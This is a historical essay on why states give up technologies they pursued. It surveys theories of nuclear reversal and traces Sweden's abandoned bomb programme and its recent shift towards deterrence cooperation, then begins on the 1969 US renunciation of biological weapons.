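# When states reverse their stance on a technology they once pursued

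## What it means for a state to reverse, and how scholars explain it

A reversal is a state's decision to stop pursuing a technology or to give up one it already has. Most governments keep a weapon or an industry once they have paid for it, but there are enough exceptions to study. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and then destroyed them. Sweden worked towards a bomb but abandoned the effort, and the United States shut down its biological weapons programme. Australia's last whaling station closed in 1978, and the government later took Japan to the International Court of Justice over whaling. Writers on artificial intelligence have begun to look to this history for precedents. *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, an essay on the history site Bunk, draws lessons for AI from the slow spread of nuclear weapons.

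Scholars have studied the nuclear cases most closely. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) reports that some thirty states explored acquiring the bomb from the 1950s to the 1980s, and that most stopped short or turned back. Nine states have nuclear weapons now. Early in the Cold War, forecasters expected 20 to 25 nuclear-armed states within a few decades, partly because they confused states that could build the bomb with states that wanted to, according to *Not That Bad* (van der Meer, 2023).

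### Stopping and campaigning

Accounts of these cases often treat as one two acts that need separate explanations. A state may stop pursuing a technology itself, and it may also campaign, pressing other states by treaty, vote, lawsuit or diplomacy to accept the same limit. Many states have stopped, but few have campaigned. Taiwan and Iraq gave up their weapons work under outside pressure, and neither became a norm champion, a state that leads in promoting an international rule. Argentina and Brazil announced in 1990 that they would abandon their programmes, in a joint declaration that contained no demands on other states.

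A state can also press others to forgo a technology that it keeps. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), opened for signature in 1968, every member except the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France forgoes nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear technology, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that members comply. Israel, India and Pakistan have never joined. The five recognised nuclear powers promise to disarm eventually, but with no deadline. Van der Meer notes that many members call this division between nuclear and non-nuclear states discriminatory. It is an example of lock-in, in which a rule preserves the advantage of those already ahead. When the United States urges another government to stay in the NPT, it asks for a sacrifice that it has not made. A state that has given up its own weapons is in a stronger position to campaign, since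 it asks others only to do what it has already done.

A government can quietly stop pursuing a technology to save money or please an ally, but campaigning against it takes years of diplomatic effort and may annoy that same ally. The reason a state stopped may therefore not explain why it went on to campaign.

### What there was to give up

States that reverse differ in how far they had got. Bourdais Park and Chung (2022), in *Sovereignty and trading states*, count only four that gave up finished nuclear weapons: South Africa, which had built its own, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which inherited theirs from the Soviet Union. Sweden, Argentina, Brazil, Switzerland, South Korea and several others stopped at an earlier stage. A state with finished weapons has to destroy them or hand them over, and outsiders can in principle check that it has done so. A state that came close gives up the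 option of building them, but its engineers keep most of what they knew. Australia gave up an industry, with its ships, jobs and sales, and its safety did not depend on whether other countries did the same.

A state that stops short of building a nuclear weapon keeps latency, the ability to build one fairly quickly. Japan is the usual example. It has been able to separate plutonium, a bomb material, since the 1970s and could probably make a weapon within months, though Levite and Dalton find little public evidence of a plan to do so. They reserve "latency" for a capability that builds up as a by-product of other work, and call the deliberate kind "hedging". The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann counts ten countries that became able to produce enough material for at least one bomb between 1939 and 2012 and went no further, according to a review by Sverre Lodgaard.

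Latency also has political uses. In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if attacked. Fuhrmann, who describes the warning in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), calls this weaponless deterrence and argues that it can make a state safer but is hard to achieve. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the head of the IAEA, was more positive. He said in 2004 that a smart state would develop only the capability, "and that is the best deterrence" (quoted in War on the Rocks). If he was even partly right, a government that stops just short of building a bomb gives up less than it appears to.

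Levite (2019) warns in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* that the count of reversals may be too high, because intelligence estimates leaned towards alarm and some governments listed as nuclear aspirants had little or no wish for the weapon. A state that never meant to build a bomb has not reversed anything, so each case needs evidence of intent as well as of laboratories.

### Why states stop

Much of the debate about causes goes back to the political scientist Scott Sagan, who set out three models in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996).

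Under the security model, a state builds the bomb to meet a military threat it cannot meet otherwise. It gives the bomb up when the threat fades or when it finds a substitute, which for many states has been an ally with nuclear weapons. Substitutes matter for other weapons too. The norm against chemical weapons held partly because military leaders had other weapons they thought more effective on the battlefield, and partly because they feared retaliation in kind. Under the security model, the NPT solves a collective action problem. Each state would like to be the only nuclear power in its region but knows it will not be, so it is willing to abstain as long as its neighbours do.

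Such a bargain depends on verification, the checks that show whether each party is keeping an agreement. The treaty that bans nuclear test explosions is still not in force, but governments have planned a network of 337 monitoring facilities for it, and van der Meer judges that the network makes a secret test almost impossible. The security model also explains why a state that has disarmed might campaign for its rivals to be bound by the same rule, since that would make it safer.

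Sagan objects mainly to how scholars have supported this model. Too often they start from a decision and work backwards to the threat that "must" have caused it, and they rely on the testimony of leaders who have every reason to say they served the national interest. Comparing states also raises a problem for the model. France began secret weapons research in 1954, and the standard explanation is that it faced the Soviet Union and doubted American protection. West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway had much the same worries but did not build a bomb.

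Under the domestic politics model, the weapon serves interests inside the state. A technology's constituency is the organisations that gain from it and defend it, such as laboratories, armed services, firms and agencies. In India, the Atomic Energy Commission was a powerful constituency for the bomb. After China tested a bomb in 1964, Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed an Indian arsenal, partly because of an estimated cost of 42 to 84 million dollars. Homi Bhabha, the head of the commission, lobbied for the bomb and estimated that fifty weapons would cost under 21 million, a figure that left out the reactors and separation plants. Shastri compromised and approved a secret project for a "peaceful" nuclear explosive. Bhabha's successor, Vikram Sarabhai, halted the work, but he died in 1971. The scientists who wanted the bomb then took their case to Indira Gandhi, and India tested a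 device in 1974 without seriously consulting its armed forces. If this model is right, a reversal should follow a change in who governs or who influences the government, whatever is happening abroad.

Etel Solingen made the domestic account more specific in "The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint" (1994). Governments backed by coalitions of banks, exporters and monetary agencies tend to drop nuclear programmes. These backers want access to foreign markets, which nuclear programmes threaten, and dislike expensive state enterprises, such as the programmes themselves. Sagan applies her analysis to Argentina and Brazil, where new civilian governments with such backing abandoned programmes that the military and the atomic bureaucracy had run as fiefdoms. On security grounds, Argentina should have wanted the bomb more after losing the Falklands War to Britain, a nuclear power, in 1982.

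Restraint can also acquire a constituency. The NPT's negotiations and review conferences have produced foreign and defence ministry officials with a professional interest in the treaty's survival, and a state with many such officials has people who can campaign for restraint.

Under the norms model, states acquire or renounce weapons because of what the choice signifies about them. Charles de Gaulle wanted a French bomb as a mark of independence and great-power rank. By the 1990s, Sagan argues, the NPT had changed what brought a state prestige. His main evidence is Ukraine, which became independent in 1991 with more than 4,000 Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory and good reason to fear Russia. Public support for keeping an arsenal rose from 18 percent in May 1992 to as much as 45 percent in the summer of 1993. Yet the parliament voted overwhelmingly in November 1994 to join the NPT as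 a non-nuclear state. Ukrainian politicians had renounced nuclear weapons in 1990 to bolster their claim to independence from Moscow, so anyone who wanted to keep the arsenal had to argue for breaking a promise. Joining the nuclear club also offered little prestige when its most recent candidates were North Korea, Iran and Iraq.

In *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009), Maria Rost Rublee extends the argument by distinguishing governments that the norm has persuaded from those that conform because defiance would damage their standing. A government that only conforms may reconsider when the pressure lifts, so its reversal may not last.

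Farago (2025), in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, replies that neither domestic politics nor norms can replace the security model, because security concerns shape both. He cautions Washington against relying on norms or democratic institutions to restrain allies who face a growing nuclear threat. Recent events give him some support. Levite and Dalton report that many South Korean politicians now call openly for nuclear latency. In June 2026, Finland's parliament removed a categorical ban on nuclear weapons from its nuclear energy law.

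Inducements, the rewards and penalties that an outside power uses to get a state to stop, also influenced Ukraine's choice a good deal. The United States helped pay for moving and destroying the weapons, and Western governments made clear that staying out of the NPT would hurt Ukraine economically. Russia, Britain and the United States also gave security assurances in the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, which the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies describes as an exchange for Ukraine's giving up the weapons (HCSS, 2025). Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022, which made such assurances less credible.

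In *Theory of Nuclear Reversal*, Rupal Mehta explains reversal mainly through inducements. She argues that outsiders succeed when they negotiate with both rewards and penalties under the threat of military force, and that the odds also depend on whether the state has a new leader and on its relationship with the United States. Levite, in *Never Say Never Again*, similarly attributes the small number of nuclear states mainly to a political climate that the United States created. Inducements explain much of why a state stops, but much less of why it campaigns for others to do the same. A government that gave up its programme for money or out of fear has little reason to recruit others, unless campaigning helps it regain good standing.

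Sagan concluded that each of his models fits some cases well and others badly. Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, sorts the later literature into five camps, adding international pressure and the benefits of a treaty to Sagan's three. Herzog also emphasises that several causes can work together.

### How a rule spreads

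*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the best-known account of how a campaign wins followers. A new norm begins with people who hold strong views about proper conduct and work through an organisation, such as a charity or an international body, to persuade a first group of governments. Adoption is slow until a tipping point, which rarely comes before about a third of all states have accepted the norm. It then speeds up, and governments adopt the rule even where nobody at home is demanding it, because they want legitimacy, do not want to stand out, and care what other leaders think of them. Eventually people stop arguing about the rule. Women's suffrage followed this course. After the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, it took until 1930 for twenty states to give women the vote, and some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years.

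Which states join also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the rule cannot achieve its purpose without it. France and Britain could be critical to banning landmines because they produced them, but a country that had never made or used landmines could not. Moral stature can also make a state critical, and they give the example of South Africa under Nelson Mandela. A state that has given up something it had may qualify on either ground, which is a good reason to expect its campaign to influence other states.

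The two authors expect the rules that spread best to be those that are clear and specific, and those that protect innocent people from bodily harm when the link between cause and injury is short. They admit that nobody has explained why tipping happens or how to predict it. Their scheme also deals mostly with states that join and explains less about states that leave. Mattiacci and Jones treat the path to nuclear weapons as non-linear, with reversal as one possible phase. On that view, a state that gives up its pursuit may later resume it.

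### Five questions for each case

These explanations locate the cause in different places, so the same five questions, put to every case, help to tell them apart.

1. What was the technology worth to the state when it stopped? A weapon with no clear use, or with a good substitute, is cheap to renounce, and a cheap renunciation is weak evidence that norms can restrain a state that badly wants something.
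2. Who defended it? The strength of the constituency, and whether anyone bought it off, outvoted it or simply waited for it to shrink, bears directly on the domestic politics model.
3. What changed? The candidates are the threat, the government, the cost, public opinion and an outside inducement. Dates help here, because a decision that came before the threat receded cannot have been a response to its receding.
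4. What did the state keep back? It may have kept latency, an exemption in the treaty text, a stockpile "for research" or the protection of an ally that still had the weapon.
5. What did the state gain by campaigning? Possible gains include rivals under the same limit, competitors under the same costs, a better reputation, and work for its diplomats. Sometimes the answer may be that its leaders believed in the cause and the country got little out of it.

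## Sweden and nuclear weapons

Between 1945 and 1968, Sweden funded research that brought it within a few years of a bomb. In the last decade of that period, its diplomats were also urging other countries to do without nuclear weapons. Sweden gave up the option on 19 August 1968, when it signed the NPT as a non-nuclear state, and it has never built a bomb. Its campaigning against nuclear weapons has since weakened. In 2024 it joined NATO, an alliance that relies on American nuclear weapons, and by 2026 its government was working with France on nuclear deterrence.

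Much of the evidence comes from the historian Thomas Jonter, who has worked through the archives of the organisations involved and interviewed participants.

### How the programme worked

After the Second World War, Sweden stayed out of military alliances so that it could be neutral in any future war. Its leaders thought this required strong armed forces, chiefly to defend against the Soviet Union. A couple of weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the military leadership asked the newly founded defence research agency (FOA) to study the new weapon. The first aim was to learn how Sweden could protect itself, but Jonter found in a 2002 report for the Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate that FOA was also interested in building a bomb from the outset. In 1948 FOA reported that the prospects for building one were good. Sweden had capable scientists and plentiful low-grade uranium,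 although it would have to spend heavily on nuclear plants.

AB Atomenergi, a company founded in 1947 to develop nuclear power, handled the civilian side of the work. The state owned four-sevenths of it, and 24 Swedish firms, mostly in energy, mining, steel and engineering, owned the rest. Under a 1949 agreement, FOA took charge of the bomb and research into its effects. AB Atomenergi was to design reactors that could make plutonium for the bomb, and a plant to extract it. The civilian programme could then serve a military one if the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, ever voted for nuclear weapons.

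Sweden chose a heavy-water reactor because it wanted to be self-sufficient. Less than one percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits easily, and most reactors need fuel enriched to contain a larger share of it. The United States tightly restricted exports of enriched uranium, and enriching Swedish uranium at home looked too costly and difficult. A heavy-water reactor can run on natural uranium because heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, slows neutrons while absorbing few of them. As the reactor runs, some of the uranium turns into plutonium. If operators change the fuel frequently, the plutonium is pure enough for weapons, and the reactor can still produce electricity. A reprocessing plant then chemically separates the plutonium from the spent fuel.

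FOA made four main studies of how to build a nuclear weapon, in 1953, 1955, 1957 and 1965. By 1955 it had concluded that Sweden could build a bomb if it could get the plutonium. It planned for 100 tactical weapons, for use on the battlefield against an invading army, and expected Swedish-made Saab fighters to deliver them.

Plutonium remained the difficulty. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) reports that in 1968 Sweden still had no reprocessing plant and no secure supply of heavy water. AB Atomenergi had studied a reprocessing plant and dropped the idea. Norway could not guarantee enough heavy water, and Sweden never built its planned heavy-water plant at Ljungaverk. The Ågesta reactor near Stockholm ran on Norwegian and American heavy water, for civilian purposes only. A second heavy-water reactor, at Marviken, never went into operation. The Saab aircraft also needed more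 work before they could carry a nuclear bomb. Even so, *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (Jonter, 2010) concludes that the programme could have produced weapons "within a few years". Sweden therefore gave up an advanced form of nuclear latency in 1968.

### Putting off the decision

Until the mid-1950s only a small circle of politicians, officers and scientists discussed the bomb. In 1954 the commander-in-chief, Nils Swedlund, published a report that called for Sweden to acquire nuclear weapons, mainly to repel an invasion but also to deter one. The political parties then had to take a position. The Conservatives were in favour, the Liberals were sympathetic but uncommitted, and the Centre Party had no view yet. The governing Social Democrats were split, and their women's federation, led by Inga Thorsson, became the strongest opponent of the bomb.

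Tage Erlander, the Social Democratic prime minister from 1946 to 1969, at first supported a Swedish bomb. He had studied physics at university, read scientific papers on nuclear research and took advice from Torsten Gustafson, a physicist and old college friend. He wanted his party to agree before he negotiated with the other parties, and to avoid a public argument in the meantime.

In February 1956 Erlander asked the party's board to postpone the decision until 1958, arguing that the government did not yet know enough about the technical side of making a bomb and that a Swedish decision to build one would complicate the disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. The delay also allowed opponents to go on organising and supporters to continue the technical preparations. Erlander got the postponement, although Thorsson told the meeting that her federation would oppose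 the bomb in public, and she and Ulla Lindström, a cabinet minister, walked out in protest.

By December 1957, Erlander had begun to change his mind. The foreign minister, Östen Undén, wrote in his diary that month that Erlander had previously favoured tactical nuclear weapons for the Swedish forces but was now almost opposed. The entry appears in Jonter (2020), *スウェーデンと原爆* ("Sweden and the atomic bomb"), a paper in Japanese. Erlander kept these doubts from the public and even from most of his party's leaders.

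In 1958 the government considered two research plans, a "device programme" to design a weapon and a "protection programme" to study how to defend the population against nuclear attack. It recommended the protection programme, arguing that it was too early for a final decision on weapons, and in July the Riksdag voted FOA more money for it. The Conservatives said they wanted tactical weapons but would not press for a decision yet.

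Weapons work continued even though the vote had looked like a refusal. Defensive research was hard to separate from offensive research, because protecting people from a bomb requires knowing what it does. Late in 1958 Erlander set up and chaired a party committee with members from both sides. Its secretary, the future prime minister Olof Palme, found a compromise under which Sweden could wait until at least the mid-1960s and continue its defence research in the meantime, but do no research aimed directly at manufacturing nuclear weapons. FOA nevertheless studied weapon designs and calculated what production would cost. Jonter concludes that "protection research" served in practice as a cover for preparations that would let Sweden move quickly to a weapon if its policy changed.

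The Liberals and the Centre Party adopted similar positions within days of the committee's report in December 1959. From then on the Conservatives were the only party in favour of the bomb.

### The opposition

While Erlander waited, his critics campaigned against the bomb. Thorsson held meetings around the country and in 1959 published a book, *No! to Swedish Atomic Weapons* (title translated). Trade unions, churches, temperance societies and peace groups joined the opposition. In 1958, 21 well-known writers, academics and church leaders signed a petition that became the founding document of the Action Network Against Swedish Nuclear Weapons, or AMSA. The network sent academics and cultural figures to speak at meetings and debates. It recruited across the political spectrum but barred communists from speaking for it or holding prominent positions, because it feared that opponents and the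 press would use them to discredit it. Swedish newspapers and magazines printed nearly 3,000 articles on the question between 1954 and 1959.

Opinion shifted a long way in eight years:

| Year | For a Swedish bomb | Against | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| 1965 | 17% | 69% | 14% |

A poll in 1967 found 19 percent in favour of Swedish nuclear weapons and 73 percent against. The polls do not show how much of this shift the campaign caused. Over the same period, three of the four parties discussed here came to favour waiting and Swedish diplomats became prominent in disarmament talks, so some voters may have followed their leaders.

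### Why the armed forces gave way

Within the Swedish state, support for the bomb came from the military command, and in the 1960s that support began to break up. One reason was that the Kennedy administration was moving away from massive retaliation, the plan to answer an attack with large-scale nuclear strikes from the outset. Swedish planners followed American thinking closely and began to reconsider how much they needed their own nuclear weapons.

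Money also weakened military support for the bomb. The army and the navy expected the air force to receive most of the nuclear budget and feared for their own budgets. The air force had doubts too, because the bomb might force it to cut or cancel the new fighter it was paying for. In 1954 the commander-in-chief had publicly demanded the weapon. In 1965 his successor reported that the nuclear decision was a matter for politicians and asked only for funds to continue research.

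The United States also influenced the Swedish military, partly by selling it other weapons. In the second half of the 1950s it allowed Sweden to buy American missile systems and manufacture them under licence. These improved Sweden's defences but made its forces dependent on American technology, which gave American officials leverage. By 1960 the United States firmly opposed a Swedish bomb. Its officials feared that if a peaceful democracy acquired one, many other countries would follow. According to National Security Council papers from 1960 to 1962, they also thought the West would gain more if Sweden spent its money on modern conventional forces.

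The United States cut the price of enriched uranium at the end of the 1950s. Light-water reactors, which use ordinary water and need enriched fuel, became much cheaper to run, and Swedish power planners turned towards them. The spent fuel from these reactors is a poorer source of weapons-grade plutonium, and buyers had to promise not to use American uranium for weapons. AB Atomenergi could now get cheaper power by abandoning the technology that FOA needed, which undermined the 1949 plan for civilian reactors to supply the military.

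The armed forces also believed that the American nuclear umbrella covered Sweden and could substitute for a Swedish bomb. A 1960 US National Security Council document stated that the United States should be ready to help Sweden, as part of a NATO or UN response, if the Soviet bloc attacked Sweden alone. Jonter found no evidence that Washington ever told the Swedish government this. Swedish officers seem to have inferred it from joint planning and their contacts with American commanders. Most Swedish military planning after 1960 assumed that American help would come, although Sweden was officially non-aligned and had never received a formal guarantee. This belief made it easier for the officers, and then for the Conservatives, to drop their support for a Swedish bomb.

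### Diplomacy before the option closed

Sweden's disarmament diplomacy began in 1957, when it took a seat on the UN Security Council and proposed a moratorium on nuclear tests. The government then still regarded disarmament mainly as a matter for the great powers, in which a small state should not take the lead. Undén also opposed the bomb on security grounds, arguing that Swedish nuclear weapons might provoke the Soviet Union into a preventive nuclear attack.

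In 1961 Erlander told Undén that he had come to agree that the bomb would make Sweden more vulnerable. They decided that Sweden would work for global disarmament. Undén asked Alva Myrdal, a sociologist who had just returned from serving as ambassador to India, to study what Sweden could do. She wrote several reports listing possible initiatives and later led the country's disarmament work. She shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1982.

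The first large initiative was the Undén Plan, which the foreign minister presented to the UN General Assembly in October 1961. States without nuclear weapons would form a "non-nuclear club" and promise not to make them, acquire them or store them for others. Undén hoped the club would press the nuclear powers to negotiate a test ban. On 4 December 1961, the General Assembly passed a resolution based on the plan, although many Western states opposed it. In the same session, it adopted by consensus an Irish resolution on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, which eventually led to the NPT.

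In February 1962, in reply to a UN inquiry about what governments would accept, Sweden declared itself ready to join a nuclear-free zone covering as much of Europe as possible, provided that the nuclear powers agreed to stop testing. Sweden was now bargaining with its own restraint, which would have been worth less if it had been unable to build a bomb. The introduction to *Swedish Disarmament Policy during the Cold War* (Jonter and Rosengren, 2013) describes the policy before 1968 as double-track, since Sweden wanted to keep the weapons option in case efforts to create an international legal framework failed. Protection research and the Undén Plan therefore ran side by side for most of a decade.

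In June 1961 a Swedish diplomat, Sverker Åström, reported that the United States was considering bringing Sweden into an enlarged disarmament committee in Geneva as one of the non-aligned countries. Jonter writes that the purpose was to involve Sweden internationally and give it hope of results, which the Americans considered essential to persuading it to renounce the bomb. Sweden accepted and joined the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in March 1962. States usually campaign against a technology, if at all, only after inducements have led them to give it up. Sweden's inducement was a seat in the negotiations, and its campaigning there was meant to lead it to renounce the bomb.

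Sweden helped to draft the NPT and was a main proponent of including disarmament commitments, so that the treaty would discriminate less against states without nuclear weapons. It signed in August 1968 and ratified in 1970. It later helped to set up the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which control exports of nuclear materials and equipment. Two Swedes, Sigvard Eklund and Hans Blix, have headed the IAEA.

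When Sweden prepared to give the IAEA wider access under an additional protocol, its nuclear inspectorate commissioned Jonter to research the country's former weapons programme. The inspectorate added Jonter's 2002 report to Sweden's declaration as evidence that the work had ended, and Jonter supplied a model that other states could use to write similar histories. Such research can help inspectors understand what a state was trying to do, which they cannot establish by visiting buildings, but it depends on the state's willingness to publish an embarrassing record.

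### Weighing the causes

Jonter attributes the reversal to several causes, and his emphasis varies. In 2010 he listed rising public opposition, the tension between civilian power and military freedom of action, American policy, and stronger international norms. In 2019 he added that it is hard to imagine the reversal without Erlander's skilful management. In 2020 he traced the outcome back to the early decision to put the weapons work inside the civilian programme. That decision had looked like a way to save effort, but it made the work slow and technically difficult, which gave the opposition time to grow.

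Opposition within his own party can explain Erlander's change of heart at least in part, because Thorsson's federation had threatened an open split almost two years before Undén recorded the change in December 1957. Majority opinion cannot explain it, because more Swedes supported the bomb than opposed it that year. Undén's diary, written at the time, is better evidence than Erlander's own recollections, which deserve the caution that Sagan urges towards leaders who explain their decisions afterwards. Public opinion mattered more later. By 1965, any government that chose the bomb would have had to defy more than two-thirds of the electorate.

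American pressure also came too late to explain much about the Social Democrats' first steps. Washington adopted its firm policy of opposition by 1960, after the Riksdag had chosen the protection programme and Erlander's committee had reported. The pressure explains much more about the retreat of the armed forces, which depended on American missiles and counted on American help. Their retreat left the Conservatives without their main ally.

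Cost mattered mostly because it forced choices between particular items. Sweden could have afforded a bomb, or at least its leaders spent heavily for two decades as if it could. But it could not easily afford both a bomb and a new fighter, or a heavy-water programme when light-water power was cheaper. Each organisation that might have defended the weapon wanted something else more.

The Soviet threat had not faded. In 1961 the government sent every citizen a leaflet that described the light, heat and wind of a nuclear explosion and explained how to prepare. Sweden's reversal can still be explained by the security model, under which a state may give up nuclear weapons when it finds a substitute, in this case the presumed American nuclear umbrella. But the model explains the officers' views better than those of Erlander and Undén, who had concluded that the bomb itself was a danger to Sweden.

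Erlander's tactic of delay was not designed to favour either side. If relations between the great powers had worsened, or if his party's supporters of the bomb had won the argument, the years of protection research would have shortened the route to a weapon. Delay led to renunciation because nearly everything that changed between 1956 and 1968 made a bomb less attractive. Erlander contributed by avoiding a commitment that Sweden would have found hard to undo, and by keeping his party together while the alternatives improved.

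### Disarmament gives way to deterrence

Sweden's campaigning weakened before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In 2008 a centre-right government did not join the states that resisted exempting India, which is outside the NPT, from Nuclear Suppliers Group rules. In 2009 it cut funding for Blix's commission on weapons of mass destruction. Jonter and Rosengren noted signs of renewed commitment a few years later. In 2017 Sweden voted at the UN for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but it then declined to join.

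Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 ended the policy of non-alignment on which Sweden's earlier diplomacy had been based. Sweden applied to join NATO without setting any preconditions about nuclear weapons. A Social Democratic government, from the party of Erlander and Myrdal, led the change in a review that lasted only from February to May. *Nordic Nukes*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that this speed left opponents little room to organise a debate on what membership would mean for nuclear policy. Ulf Kristersson, then leader of the opposition, pledged to follow Norway and Denmark in prohibiting nuclear weapons on national territory in peacetime, but his pledge did not cover wartime.

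In 2025, news reports claimed that some Swedish politicians wanted to restart a national nuclear weapons programme. The chief of defence, General Michael Claesson, replied that Sweden was now part of NATO's deterrence and that "there is no further need for any arrangement that includes nuclear weapons", as The Daily Signal reported in *Sweden's Top General Sets Record Straight on Rumors Over Nuclear Weapons Program*. His reasoning resembled that of officers in the 1960s, except that the security guarantee was now written into a treaty.

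Confidence in the American part of that guarantee then became the issue. In January 2026 Kristersson, by then prime minister, revealed that Sweden was in very early talks with France and Britain about nuclear cooperation, with no concrete proposals, according to Breaking Defense's *Sweden weighs Franco-British nuclear weapons cooperation* (2026). In early February Claesson said that Europe should consider developing its own nuclear deterrent to reduce its future military dependence on the United States. Later that month the defence minister, Pål Jonson, said that Sweden should permit nuclear weapons on its territory in wartime, without saying whose. *Sweden and the erosion of the nuclear taboo* (2026), by the Warsaw think tank OSW, describes these statements.

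The French option developed fastest. On 2 March President Emmanuel Macron proposed "forward deterrence", a set of bilateral arrangements with European partners. Kristersson and the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, agreed to talks and stressed that NATO remained the foundation of Europe's nuclear deterrence (Nordic Defence Sector, *Sweden and Denmark in dialogue with France on deterrence*). A French-Swedish nuclear steering group held its first meeting in Paris on 23 April and agreed a roadmap (Swedish Prime Minister's Office, *Sweden and France held a meeting in the Nuclear Steering Group*, 2026).

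Military cooperation followed in the autumn. Swedish Gripen fighters joined Steadfast Noon, NATO's annual nuclear exercise, which began on 13 October, according to the government's press release *Sverige deltar i Steadfast Noon* (2026). From 16 to 18 November, Rafale fighters from France's Strategic Air Forces flew with Gripens over northern Sweden. The Swedish Armed Forces' *Excalibur* describes this as the first joint exercise under forward deterrence and says it involved no nuclear weapons. Denmark was also moving toward nuclear cooperation, with Frederiksen due to sign a strategic nuclear agreement with France on 3 December, according to B.T.'s *Danmark bruger franske atomvåben til at gøre Putin usikker* (2026).

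Jimmie Åkesson, who leads the right-wing Sweden Democrats, wants to go further. He has called for Sweden to revive its old programme and consider its own weapons, according to a Bloomberg article that Zhuravlov (2026) summarised for the Ukrainian site DSnews. The government has not taken up his call. Jonson told Bloomberg that there were no current plans to place nuclear weapons in Sweden, but that in a war the government would have to consider any option that could ensure the country's survival. Undén had used Sweden's restraint to press the nuclear powers to disarm, but Kristersson wants the democratic ones to stay armed. He told voters that he feared democracies might give up their nuclear weapons while dictatorships kept theirs, and asked whether the region would be better off if only Russia had them.

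The September 2026 election did not change this course. Parliament confirmed Kristersson for another term on 30 November, and Xinhua's *Swedish PM unveils new gov't, outlines policy agenda* (2026) reported his four-party cabinet on 4 December. Jonson kept his post, and the Sweden Democrats are not in the cabinet.

Åkesson's proposal would require Sweden to leave the NPT or break it, and it has little public support. In a Novus poll from early 2026, 17 percent of Swedes favoured developing their own nuclear weapons and 68 percent opposed it, almost the same as in 1965. Swedes are more divided about relying on other countries' weapons. In a 2025 Novus poll, 41 percent supported stationing allied nuclear weapons in Sweden and 55 percent opposed it.

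## The United States and biological weapons

Unlike Sweden, which renounced a weapon it had not finished, the United States had a working arsenal of biological weapons, which use living organisms to cause disease, when President Richard Nixon renounced them on 25 November 1969. The Cold War arms race was at its height, and American intelligence knew little about Soviet work in the field. Nixon did not make his decision conditional on a treaty or on Soviet actions. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the whole class of weapons but has no system for members to check on one another. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly violated it on a vast scale.

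### The arsenal and the scandals

The American programme began in 1942. In *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Ed Regis's history of the programme, the arms control scholar Jonathan Tucker attributes its survival after the Second World War to bureaucratic momentum and fear of a covert attack. By the late 1960s the army had a research centre at Fort Detrick in Maryland, a production plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas, and a store of filled munitions, some that would have killed people and others that would have made them too ill to fight. Large trials had suggested that such weapons could reach an entire city's population.

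The programme was nevertheless small. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, put the cost of agents and delivery systems at 7 million dollars a year and measured the stock in pounds rather than tons, according to meeting minutes reprinted in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014). The American stock of chemical weapons, by comparison, was about 30,000 tons.

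Most of the controversy was over chemical weapons. In 1968 an open-air test of nerve gas went wrong at the army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah and killed some 3,000 sheep nearby. The army's dumping of old chemical munitions at sea became another scandal. In Vietnam, American forces used herbicides to strip away cover and destroy crops, and tear gas to drive enemy soldiers into the open. Many governments thought this use of tear gas broke the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The United States had signed the protocol but had not ratified it. In July 1969 nerve agent leaked at an American depot on Okinawa and exposed about two dozen people.

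None of these incidents involved a biological weapon. But officials and journalists referred to chemical and biological warfare together as CBW, and the criticism extended to both.

### The review of 1969

Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary, expected the criticism to get worse. On 30 April 1969 he wrote to Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, to ask for an immediate review by the National Security Council, the president's main forum for foreign and defense policy. Kissinger agreed and told Nixon that a study was needed because existing policy was uncertain and public concern was growing. On 28 May, *National Security Study Memorandum 59* (Kissinger, 1969) ordered the departments to examine the threat, the circumstances in which the United States might use such weapons, and the American position on arms control. Nixon later said it was the first such review in more than 15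 years.

Kissinger was also hearing from Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had become a friend over lunches at the university. In 1963 Meselson had visited Fort Detrick as a consultant to the government's arms control agency, and a colonel there told him that the army wanted biological weapons because they would be cheaper than nuclear ones. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, Meselson recalls thinking that this was the best possible reason to get rid of them. The United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries could not, so it had every interest in keeping strategic weapons expensive. After the 1968 election, he and Kissinger ran into each other at Boston airport. Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers.

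The president's science advisers reached a similar conclusion in a separate study, finished in the summer of 1969. They recommended that the United States renounce offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy the stocks. They thought the weapons could add little to nuclear deterrence. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, pressed these findings on Kissinger in a memorandum of 22 October. He also urged him to publicise any renunciation widely, because past policy had left the public with a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity". *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) summarises the memorandum.

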